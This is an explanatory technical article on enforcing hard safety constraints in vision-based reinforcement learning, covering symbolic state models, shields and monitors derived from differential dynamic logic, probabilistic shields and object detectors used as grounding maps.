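# Enforcing Safety Constraints on Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic State Models

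## Learning from pixels and the case for a separate safety model

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In vision-based reinforcement learning, the agent observes its environment through images from a camera or a game screen. The method is attractive when nobody can specify by hand what a good controller should do for every possible image. But a robot trained this way learns that collisions reduce its reward by colliding, and the standard method doesn't guarantee that it will ever stop.

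One line of research addresses this by keeping a symbolic state alongside the image. This is a short list of named quantities, such as the positions of the robot and nearby hazards. A safety model written over these quantities formally defines what counts as unsafe and how the safety-relevant objects move. The safety rules apply to the symbolic state, while the learner still uses the whole image to earn reward.

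The Atari game Road Runner illustrates the division. The player steers a bird that picks up bird seed for points while avoiding a car and a pursuing coyote. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) ran their system FOSSIL on this game. Their safety model includes the car and the coyote. It omits the bird seed, which is important for the score but has no effect on whether the bird survives.

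### What the agent optimises

Researchers model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In Road Runner, the agent receives the screen image as its state, its actions are joystick moves, and its rewards are points.

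A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it assigns a probability to each action. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes. Safety matters to this goal only to the extent that it changes that average.

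Policy-gradient methods pursue the goal with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs action probabilities. The agent acts under the current network and records what happens. A training step then adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by a better return than usual become more probable and the others less so. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, gathers this experience in batches and limits how far a single update can move the policy, which makes training steadier. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2021) extends PPO in VSRL (Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning), the successor to FOSSIL from much the same team.

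An end-to-end policy is a network that maps raw images to actions without a hand-built description of the scene in between. It is appealing because engineers don't have to decide in advance which features of the image matter, a slow job that they often leave incomplete.

### Why learning from images is dangerous

An untrained network is as likely to move the agent in front of the car as away from it. The probability of the bad move falls only after the agent has made it and received a low return. With images, the network must also learn to avoid that move across many different pictures of the same danger, with the car a little higher or the coyote half hidden behind it, and nothing built into the network identifies these as one situation.

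Hunt and colleagues write that learning such policies can take millions of unsafe actions. Their own counts, from small simulated tasks, are lower but still large. Plain PPO took 14,108 unsafe actions while learning a game of collecting Xs and avoiding Os, and 13,983 while learning to follow another car at a set distance. In two navigation tasks with obstacles, the counts were 3,733 and 3,819. Each figure is the median total from at least four training runs. PPO also did not always learn a policy that avoided the hazards. VSRL's count was zero in all four tasks.

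The problem also occurs without images, though images make it worse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car whose network received only four numbers, for position and heading. Without protection, the car was still crashing into walls when the simulation ended.

An agent can make all its mistakes in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, so that only the finished policy runs on a real machine. This works if the finished policy is safe. For an agent that maximises expected return, that depends on whether the reward reflects every safety priority that matters and whether anyone can check the result.

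### Penalties and test runs

A designer can put safety into the reward by subtracting points when the agent breaks a rule, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose that breaking the rule in some situation gains the agent an extra return $g$, and that a penalty $p$ follows with probability $q$. An agent that maximises expected return will break the rule whenever $g > qp$, so to choose $p$ well, the designer has to know $g$ and $q$ in every situation the agent might meet. According to IBM's *Formally safe symbolic reinforcement learning on visual inputs*, a patent on the same template-matching design as FOSSIL, the bird in Road Runner scores more near the end of the first level by dying for bird seed than by surviving to finish, though nobody designed the scoring to reward this. Hunt and colleagues give a more serious example, asking what reward would correctly trade a pedestrian's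 life against battery efficiency.

Making the penalty for unsafe actions very large may hurt performance, as a grid-world experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues suggests. A robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. The unprotected learner reached the maximum reward without the large penalty, but never with it. Fulton and colleagues found a similar problem with FOSSIL, which already blocked unsafe actions. When they also penalized the agent for attempting those actions, overall performance fell and the agent did not learn to stay away from unsafe states. These are small experiments, and a patient engineer might tune a penalty that works for one task, but the agent would still learn from the penalty only after committing violations.

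Testing whether a finished policy is safe can take an impractical number of miles. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation in 2016, calculates how many a self-driving fleet would need. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that fatality rate, the chance of its driving $n$ miles without a death would be $(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})^n$. Claiming with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers requires an $n$ that brings this chance down to 5%, which is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be informative about the injury rate.

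A decade later, that mileage looks feasible. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the robotaxis of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo have covered 271 million miles without a driver. This is nearly the RAND distance, although the RAND threshold also requires that there be no deaths. By Waymo's own estimate, its robotaxis had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A contributor to a safety-engineering mailing list pointed out in a December 2025 thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

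Large fleets therefore weaken the claim that statistical evidence is unobtainable, but they help less with a system that is still learning. The miles come from cars already on the road, so they can't inform the decision to allow those cars on the road in the first place. The evidence also applies to only one version of the software. Fulton and colleagues argue that a purely statistical approach should require complete recertification after even a slight modification, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the fatal Uber crash in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a system stays safe after small changes. During training the policy changes with every update, so any record of safe behaviour describes an earlier policy.

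### Hard constraints and limits on average cost

Much research on safe reinforcement learning still penalizes unsafe events but counts the penalties separately from the reward. The algorithm looks for the highest return that keeps the expected total penalty within a limit. The designer no longer has to decide how many points of reward a collision should subtract, but the limit applies only to an average. A limit of 0.01 collisions per episode allows ten collisions in a thousand episodes. An average limit may be sensible for wear or energy use, where harm adds up and good days can offset bad ones, but it is ill-suited to collisions with people. Other methods guarantee safety with high probability, which still leaves a smaller chance of harm.

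A hard constraint is a rule that must hold at every step, including during training. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events may unfold over time, and use only safety specifications. If an agent violates a safety specification, it does so by some definite step, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. "The tank must never overflow" is a safety specification, but "The robot must eventually reach the door" is not, because a late robot might still get there.

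To enforce a hard constraint, a system needs to know at least roughly how the agent and the danger move, as well as which states are forbidden. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, because by the time it is in a state anyone would call unsafe, no action helps. A safety model separate from the reward and the policy is useful because it supplies this knowledge before training starts, when the agent could otherwise gain it only by driving off the cliff. The guarantee that the constraint holds at every step is only as good as the model and the information fed into it.

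### From symbolic policies to symbolic safety rules

The idea of turning pixels into symbols inside a reinforcement learner originated outside safety research. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) describes a system in which one neural component converts the screen into objects with types and positions, and a second component learns to act on those symbols alone. On a simple game with randomly placed objects, it did far better than a conventional deep network. It also had a weakness relevant to later work, because a policy that acts only on symbols cannot use information they leave out. The system recorded only relations between nearby objects to keep learning fast, so it could settle on a policy worse than the best available.

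The safety methods came from formal verification, the use of proofs to establish that a system obeys its specification. Alshiekh and colleagues posted their shielding method in 2017 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2018. A shield checks each action against the safety specification and either limits the agent to safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice. At the same conference, Fulton and Platzer (2018) presented *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, which derives the check from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. FOSSIL followed at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) released VSRL in a preprint, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared under the same title at a 2021 conference on hybrid systems.

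Hunt and colleagues aimed to drop two assumptions they found in earlier work on formal constraints. The first was that the symbolic state is noise-free, typically because the software reads object positions directly from the simulator's memory. A robot must instead infer positions from imperfect perception. The second was that the whole reward depends on the same symbols as the safety rules. In Road Runner, the system would then have to track every piece of bird seed, which requires more labelled data and ties the system to one game's scoring even where another game poses the same dangers.

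The first charge is fair, but the second does not apply to all of the earlier work. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that received only screen images as it played the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The shield took depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers from the simulator and enforced two rules about when the submarine had to surface and when it must not. The agent broke neither rule and scored as well as it did without the shield. So an end-to-end policy under symbolic rules already existed in 2017, but it had no way to get the symbols from the image. FOSSIL and VSRL added that step. They still need a model of how things move, and VSRL's guarantee assumes that this model is accurate.

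At each step, the policy network reads the whole image and proposes an action. Separately, a grounding map turns the same image into a symbolic state. FOSSIL does this by matching small pictures of the car, the coyote and the bird against the screen, while VSRL uses an object detector trained beforehand. A monitor, which is a test derived from the safety model, then checks whether the proposed action is permitted in that symbolic state. If it is, the agent carries it out. If not, a fixed rule replaces it with a permitted one. The monitor and the rule together make up the shield. The environment then returns a reward and the next image, and the policy learns from them as usual.

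In the IBM patent's worked example, the grounding map places the road runner at (100, 124) and the coyote at (130, 129). One rule forbids moving right when the coyote is less than 31 units to the right and less than 6 units above or below. The coyote is 30 units to the right and 5 units off vertically, so the monitor removes "right" and leaves left, up and down. Any bird seed just beyond the coyote has no coordinates in the symbolic state, so it doesn't affect the safety check. It does appear in the image, so the policy can still learn to go around the coyote to get it.

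## How a safety model becomes a test on actions

A handwritten rule against moving towards a nearby coyote is easy to check, but a bird that obeys it at every step may still not survive. The coyote may be faster than the engineer thought, or the bird may get trapped in a corner while obeying the rule. One way to justify a rule is to prove a theorem about continuous motion and derive the test from the proof. Another is to divide the world into a finite number of states and have a computer calculate how dangerous each action is in each state.

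### Programs that include motion

FOSSIL and VSRL rely on proof. Their safety models use differential dynamic logic, which Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduces in two parts: hybrid programs, which describe how a system behaves, and formulas, which state properties of those programs. Hybrid programs consist of a few building blocks:

- $x := e$ sets the variable $x$ to the value of $e$, and $x := *$ sets it to any real number.
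- $?Q$ tests whether condition $Q$ is true and discards the run if it isn't.
- $\{x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q\}$ lets $x$ change according to a differential equation, for any length of time, as long as $Q$ stays true.
- $\alpha;\beta$ runs $\alpha$ and then $\beta$.
- $\alpha \cup \beta$ runs either one.
- $\alpha^*$ repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero.

Several of these leave a choice open. Platzer's reasons are that nobody knows exactly what the car in front will do, and that a modeller may prefer to leave out the details of the controller even when they are known. Open choices suit reinforcement learning well because nobody can predict which action a half-trained network will pick. The model therefore allows any action that passes its tests, and the proof has to cover every allowed action.

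The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$. The safety claim for a controlled system then has this form:

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [\{\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}\}^*]\ \text{safe}$$

Here "init" describes the permitted starting states, "ctrl" the actions the controller may choose, and "plant" the equations of motion. The star repeats the cycle of deciding and moving. The whole formula means that a system starting in "init" is safe after any number of cycles. Since the motion in "plant" may stop at any time, the claim also covers the moments between decisions.

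Writing the claim this precisely can expose missing assumptions. Platzer's example is a ball that starts at height $H$ and bounces. The seemingly obvious claim that the ball never rises above $H$ is false as first written, because the ball might start with an upward speed. Platzer's corrected formula adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards, and that bounces neither add nor remove speed.

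### A car approaching a stop sign

Fulton and colleagues illustrate the method with a car at position $x$, moving at speed $v$ towards a stop sign at position $m$. The car can brake with deceleration $b$ or speed up with acceleration $A$, and it makes a new choice at least every $T$ seconds. The safety condition is $x \le m$. The controller is

$$a := -b\ \cup\ \big(?\,2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(AT^2 + 2Tv);\ a := A\big)$$

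and the plant, which starts a clock $t$ at zero in each cycle, is

$$\{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ v \ge 0\ \&\ t \le T\}$$

Braking has no test in front of it, so the car may always brake. Accelerating requires the inequality to hold.

The inequality comes from school physics. A car that brakes steadily from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. If the car chooses to accelerate, it may be committed to that choice for $T$ seconds. In that time it covers $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2$ and reaches speed $v + AT$, and only then can it brake. Both distances have to fit in front of the sign:

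$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} \le m - x$$

Multiplying by $2b$ and collecting terms gives the test in the controller.

Suppose the car is travelling at 6 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and chooses an action every half second. The right-hand side of the test is 36 + 6 × 6.5 = 75. Dividing by $2b = 8$ gives a required distance of 9.375 m. A direct calculation gives the same distance, since half a second of acceleration covers 3.25 m and brings the car to 7 m/s, and braking from 7 m/s to a stop takes another 6.125 m.

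The car would stop in only 4.5 m if it braked immediately from 6 m/s. Between 4.5 m and 9.375 m from the sign, it is still safe but may only brake. Most of this margin comes from deciding only twice a second. With a decision every tenth of a second, the required distance would fall to about 5.4 m.

### Proving the rule for every future step

The car may go through any number of cycles, so nobody can check them one at a time. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a condition $J$ that is true at the start and remains true after each cycle. It has three obligations:

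$$\text{init} \rightarrow J \qquad\quad J \rightarrow \text{safe} \qquad\quad J \rightarrow [\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}]\,J$$

For the stop sign, $J$ is $v^2 \le 2b(m-x)$ and $v \ge 0$, which means the car can still stop in time. Fulton and colleagues require $J$ to hold at the start, so "init" implies $J$. $J$ also implies safety, because $v^2$ is never negative and $b$ is positive, so $m - x$ can't be negative.

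The proof of the remaining obligation has one case for each action. While the car brakes, $v^2$ and $2b(m-x)$ both fall at the rate $2bv$, so the inequality between them still holds. If the car accelerates, the test has already shown that it could still stop after accelerating for the full $T$ seconds, and stopping is easier if it accelerates for less time.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, carries out such arguments by breaking programs into smaller pieces. To prove $P$ after $\alpha \cup \beta$, it proves $P$ after $\alpha$ and $P$ after $\beta$. To prove $P$ after the test $?Q$, it proves that $Q$ implies $P$. If a differential equation has a known solution, the prover can replace the equation with a statement about that solution at every time $t \ge 0$. These steps eventually leave only arithmetic on real numbers. Platzer lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft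 collision-avoidance system ACAS X among the applications that researchers have verified with the tool.

A proof of this kind doesn't establish that the controller always has a permitted action. $[?Q]P$ is true whenever $Q$ is false, because no run passes the test. A controller whose tests all fail is therefore in a stuck state, where it satisfies every safety formula but has no permitted action. The car avoids stuck states because braking needs no test. Hunt and colleagues exclude them for VSRL by assuming that every state the agent reaches through safe actions has at least one safe action available.

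### From proof to monitor

Fulton and Platzer turn the proved model into a monitor for a learning agent by writing the controller as a list of actions, each with its own condition. The monitor permits an action when that action's condition holds. For the stop sign, it always permits braking and permits acceleration when the inequality holds.

Models with less convenient controllers need more work, which a method called ModelPlex automates within KeYmaera X. It starts with the question of whether any run of the model leads from the current state to a given next state. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how ModelPlex reduces this question to a single pass through the loop and then simplifies it using proof steps, so that the final test is provably at least as strict as the model requires. The test contains no programs, differential equations,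 or quantifiers such as "for all" or "there exists", so a computer can evaluate it by plugging in the current numbers.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on a safety model for self-driving cars, contrasts ModelPlex with online reachability analysis, which calculates possible futures while the system runs. ModelPlex does the difficult computation beforehand. According to Hunt and colleagues, the remaining check grows only linearly with the number of object types.

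ModelPlex can produce two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks a decision. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it as a function that takes a state and an action and returns true only if "ctrl" permits that action in that state. A model monitor checks the outcome by comparing the observed movement with "plant".

Suppose the car from the example brakes at 6 m/s on an icy road. According to the model, half a second of braking should slow it to 4 m/s over 2.5 m. Instead, it slides almost 2.9 m and is still moving at 5.5 m/s. The controller monitor correctly permitted braking, but the model monitor fails because no run of the model produces this movement.

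Fulton and Platzer use both monitors, and their guarantee holds as long as both pass. VSRL uses only the controller monitor. Its safety proof works one step at a time. If $J$ holds now, the monitor permits the action and the world moves as "plant" describes, then $J$ holds at the next step. VSRL assumes that the world moves this way and never checks it while running. A model monitor would detect that the assumption had failed, but only after the unexpected movement, when the car might already be unable to stop. In Fulton and Platzer's system, when the model monitor fails, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to situations that the model covers.

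### Calculating risk state by state

Fulton and colleagues note that their approach doesn't depend on this logic. An engineer can also describe the safety-relevant part of the world as a finite Markov decision process with the unsafe states marked. For a worst-case guarantee, the engineer can replace some of the transition probabilities with an opponent's moves, which turns the model into a game.

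Let $V(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state $s$, assuming the best possible choices from then on. For unsafe states, $V$ is 1. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the average of $V$ over the states that might come next:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

A computer can find these values by working backwards from the unsafe states, repeatedly setting $V(s)$ to the risk of the safest action in $s$ until the values stop changing. The monitor then permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\lambda$. The calculation can also cover only a fixed number of future steps, called the lookahead.

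With unlimited lookahead and $\lambda = 0$, this is a classical shield, which enforces the hard constraint that every permitted action must leave the agent some way to stay safe forever. But in a noisy world, nearly every action may carry some small risk, so a classical shield may block most useful actions. Probabilistic shields use a positive threshold, which permits more actions but gives up the hard constraint.

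The threshold can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold applies the same $\lambda$ in every state. A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one available. For instance, it might permit any action whose risk is at most 1.25 times the minimum. A relative shield always permits the safest action, so the agent is never left without an action. But if the safest action has a 60% risk of disaster, this shield also permits one with a 75% risk. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that relative thresholds therefore give no guarantee for the whole run.

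### Stuck states and risk that adds up

With an absolute threshold, the agent may reach a state where every action is too risky, for example because the lookahead is too short. Suppose a shield looks five steps ahead and a car is heading for a cliff. While the edge is more than five steps away, the shield assigns zero risk to every action, including full acceleration. By the time the edge comes within range, the car may be going too fast to stop, so no action passes.

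Scarbro and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on how likely a permitted action is to lead to a stuck state, by constructing a system in which this happens with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In a particular system, a longer lookahead or a different $\lambda$ may solve the problem. Otherwise something outside the shield has to take over, such as an emergency stop or a human operator. This is reasonable for a robot on a factory floor but much less so for an aircraft in flight.

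If the agent never gets stuck, its risk still accumulates, because it can take a new risk at every step. Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n$$

The proof starts with a single permitted action, after which the agent has a probability of at least $1-\lambda$ of not being in an unsafe state. If there are no stuck states, every state that still has a safe continuation also has another permitted action, so the argument repeats and the probability bound is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ at each step.

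The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a state with a permitted action, can't reach a stuck state, and always knows exactly which state it is in. It also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. Even under these assumptions, the bound is weak over long runs. With a threshold of $\lambda = 0.01$, it only limits the probability of disaster over 100 steps to 63%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0001.

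No proof could tighten the bound, because Scarbro and colleagues give an example in which the agent's total risk equals it exactly. In that example, the agent repeatedly takes an action with probability $\lambda$ of disaster, even though it could stay safe. Many agents would have a much lower risk, but a shield has to work for whatever policy the agent learns. When the agent has to estimate its state from an image, the theorem no longer applies, and the conformal shields that Scarbro and colleagues build for that case have no comparable guarantee.

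### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A designer usually wants to limit the total risk, for example to at most a 20% chance of a crash during a run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a shield can enforce such a limit without being stricter than necessary.

One of their examples shows why testing each action separately isn't enough. An agent passes through three states. In each of the first two it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and in the third it faces a 10% chance whatever it does. If it takes one of the optional risks, its total risk is 19%, which is within the limit of 20%. If it takes both, the total is 27.1%. Yet each risky action, considered in its own state, has a risk of 19%, so an absolute threshold of 20% permits both. To enforce the limit, the shield has to track the agent's earlier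 actions.

An ideal shield would make every policy safe and leave already safe policies unchanged. A classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can do both, even if it has memory.

Their proof reduces to a coin-toss example. Suppose the risk limit is 50% and a fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right room, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a 50% risk, which is acceptable. A policy that would choose it in both has a 100% risk. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. If the shield permits the fatal action in both rooms, it permits the unacceptable policy. If it blocks the fatal action in either room,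 it interferes with an acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield calculates risk as though the agent would behave as safely as possible everywhere the shield hasn't observed. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it lets some unsafe ones through. A pessimistic shield calculates risk using the worst possible behaviour instead, which guarantees that the risk limit is met.

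In the three-state example, suppose the agent takes the first risky action half the time. The optimistic shield permits this because the total risk will be 14.5% if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the total will be about 23% if the agent takes every remaining risk. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a classical one, so the guarantee gave the agent no extra freedom.

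A compromise is to find a safe shield that can't permit any more policies without breaking the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that such "saturated" shields always exist. In the coin example, one permits the fatal action in the left room and another in the right room.

They also describe a way to approach a saturated shield step by step. The method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through records of what agents have tried to do and permits each choice that keeps the shield safe. The order matters because permitting a useless risk early can leave no room for a valuable one later. The method can also run during training, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. Changing it within an episode can let unsafe policies through, even if each version of the shield is safe. The main weakness is that building a permissive shield may take a very large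 number of recorded choices.

### Shields for uncertain probabilities

All these calculations assume known transition probabilities, which engineers rarely have. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a set of possible values. Its shield limits the total risk of a run even if an opponent picks the worst values for the agent from these sets.

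The shield uses a violation budget, which starts at the permitted probability of breaking the rule. Whenever the agent acts, it must also assign a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, can't exceed the current budget, and each one must be at least the shield's estimate of the lowest achievable risk in that state. This minimum ensures that the agent always has a valid way to continue.

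Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys this shield is safe and that, under further conditions, the shield rules out no safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the two shields receive different information. In the coin example, an agent with a budget of 50% would have to announce before the toss whether to assign 100% to the left room and nothing to the right, or the reverse. The shield therefore also receives the agent's plan for the room that the toss does not select.

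Safety holds even if the shield uses only a symbolic state that describes part of the world, such as the positions of hazards, provided that this description is correct. The result that the shield doesn't exclude safe policies also requires the history of symbolic states to determine the full history. A game in which bird seed appears at random would break this condition if the symbolic state omitted the seed. The shield would still be safe, but the theorem wouldn't show that the agent could earn as much reward as the best safe policy.

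The sets of probabilities can come from data. For each state and action, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues run a simulator many times, count the outcomes, and calculate an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. Counting can't show that an outcome is impossible. If a robot never slips in 1,000 attempts, a standard 95% interval still includes slipping probabilities up to about 0.4%. The method therefore requires knowing in advance either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition.

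In experiments on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. Their shields met the required safety level wherever there was enough data to build one. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. A shield that treated observed frequencies as the true probabilities often earned good rewards but frequently fell short on safety when samples were small or moderate. Each safety figure came from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. This is enough to detect a shield that fails often, but evidence about rare failures has to come from the theorem.

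### Building a shield automatically

Few reinforcement learning researchers know how to write a formal model, and until recently they also had to connect the tools themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) addresses both problems with TempestPy, a Python library that calculates shields, and MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries.

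The user first runs a single command that translates the grid world into PRISM, a standard language for probabilistic models. TempestPy then calculates the risk of every action in every state, once, before training begins. Finally, the user chooses a threshold and wraps the environment in the shield, which gives the learning algorithm a list of permitted actions at each step. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the one with the lowest risk, so the agent can always move, but the threshold no longer limits its risk in those states.

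Pranger and Könighofer tested the tool on two tasks, averaging five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to cross tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents. An unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other task, a second character patrolled the grid and the threshold was zero. The shield treated this character as an opponent that might make the worst possible move, although the character followed a fixed route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided capture, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid it effectively.

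The convenience depends on the grid world, where the program that runs the game already contains the exact position of every object, so the formal model and the environment match by construction. In other environments, the user has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. For a robot with a camera, that function is the grounding map, and the user also needs a model of the robot's motion.

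### What each approach costs

Proving a model safe in differential dynamic logic takes expert time. Hunt and colleagues describe the verification of hybrid systems as "undecidable in theory and difficult in practice". No algorithm can settle every case, so a person may have to find the invariant and guide the prover. A new environment needs a new model and a new proof, though VSRL avoided much of this work in three of its four tasks by reusing verified models of cruise control and ground robots from earlier research. Once complete, a proof covers every position, every speed and any length of time. The stop-sign test works for all values of $b$, $A$ and $T$ that meet the stated conditions, so nothing needs to be recalculated when the car gets better brakes.

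The finite approach replaces most of the proof work with computation, but the number of states grows quickly. On a 16-by-16 grid, an agent has 256 possible positions. Each additional moving object multiplies the number of states by 256, so two more objects give almost 17 million, even without speed or direction. TempestPy stores every state separately, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small problems. The growth is a bigger problem when the probabilities are learned from data. With four actions and 10,000 samples for each state and action, the 17 million states would require about 670 billion simulated steps, unless the modeller could exploit some regularity in the world.

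Engineers can reduce the number of states by making each one coarser. For a simulated aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, Scarbro and colleagues used 15 states, combining five ranges of distance from the line with three ranges of heading. Each coarse state covers many real positions, some more dangerous than others, so the calculated risk is reliable only if the model's transitions account for all of them.

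## How symbolic states are read from images

The stop sign monitor needs the car's speed and its distance to the sign, and the Road Runner monitor needs the coordinates of the bird and the coyote, but an image is only a grid of pixel values. At every step, the grounding map has to turn that grid into the quantities or facts the safety model uses, fast enough for the agent to act on them.

The safety model also determines which objects the map has to extract from the image. A monitor is a formula with a fixed set of variables, so objects that those variables don't represent can't change the monitor's result. In the game where the agent collects Xs and avoids Os, Hunt and colleagues therefore extract only the positions of the agent and the Os. The Xs don't need a detector because they affect only the reward, like the bird seed in Road Runner.

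### Template matching

FOSSIL starts from the screen image and one small picture, called a template, for each safety-relevant object. In the simplest form of template matching, a program slides the template across the image, calculates a similarity score at each position and returns the position with the highest score. Fulton and colleagues use a variant called quality-aware template matching, which also accounts for how distinctive a match is, so a patch of plain road that resembles many others gets a low score. The output is a pair of coordinates for each object.

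The method needs no labelled scenes, only a cropped picture of each object. This suits Atari games, which draw an object from the same few pictures every time. It would work much less well on a street, where a car looks different from every angle and distance and another vehicle may hide half of it. A search for the best match always produces a result, even when the object isn't on the screen, so the system needs a minimum score for reporting an object. Raising that minimum reduces false reports but makes the system more likely to miss real hazards.

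Fulton and colleagues leave open how to ensure the matcher is robust. They suggest verifying that the objects it detects don't vanish between frames, that their movements are physically plausible, and that certain changes in rotation or lighting don't affect its output. Existing tools aren't well suited to this. Provers for physical motion typically handle 10 to 15 differential equations, far fewer than the number of pixels in an image. Tools for checking image networks can handle many pixels but don't model how the scene changes over time.

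### A detector trained on pasted pictures

VSRL detects objects with a neural network modelled on CenterNet, an object detector from 2019. Training the network requires only one picture of each object and one of the background. A program makes new images for every round of training by pasting the objects onto the background at random positions and rotating or flipping them. Because the program chose the positions, it already has the correct ones for each image. Hunt and colleagues train the network this way before the agent takes its first action.

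The network takes a greyscale image as input and consists of the first layers of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, up to the end of the first residual block. These layers shrink the image to a quarter of its height and width. For $N$ types of object, the network outputs $N+2$ numbers for each cell of the smaller grid. The first $N$ form a heat map, giving the probability that the cell contains the centre of an object of each type. The last two are offsets, which restore the precision lost in shrinking. If the heat map peaks at cell (25, 14) and the offsets are 1 and 2, the object's detected position is (4 × 25 + 1, 4 × 14 + 2), or (101, 58).

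A cell counts as a detection if its probability is at least 0.5 and no cell in the surrounding 3-by-3 block has a higher probability. The second condition prevents duplicate detections of the same object. It also means that two hazards of the same type usually count as one if their centres fall in neighbouring cells. This does little harm because the reported position is only a few pixels from that of the missed hazard.

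Nearly every cell in a training image is background, so an ordinary loss function would be dominated by cells that are easy to get right. VSRL uses a version of the focal loss, which gives more weight to the difficult ones:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum \begin{cases}(1-\hat y)^2\,\log \hat y & \text{if } y = 1\\[2pt] (1-y)^4\,\hat y^{\,2}\,\log(1-\hat y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is the number of objects in the image, $\hat y$ is the predicted probability for a cell, and $y$ is the target, which is 1 at the centre of an object and falls off around it. At a true centre, the factor $(1-\hat y)^2$ is 0.81 if the network predicts 0.1, but only 0.01 if it predicts 0.9, so training concentrates on the centres that the network fails to detect. The factor $(1-y)^4$ reduces the penalty for false detections near a true centre. For a cell with a target of 0.8, it is 0.0016. The offsets are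 trained with a separate squared-error loss.

The full CenterNet works on real photographs and processes 52 to 142 of them per second, so speed need not be an obstacle. VSRL's shortened version, which keeps only the first layers, is suited to simple drawings. Its output for each cell depends on a patch of the image at most 43 pixels wide, which is enough to recognise a red circle but usually too little context to recognise a pedestrian behind a parked van.

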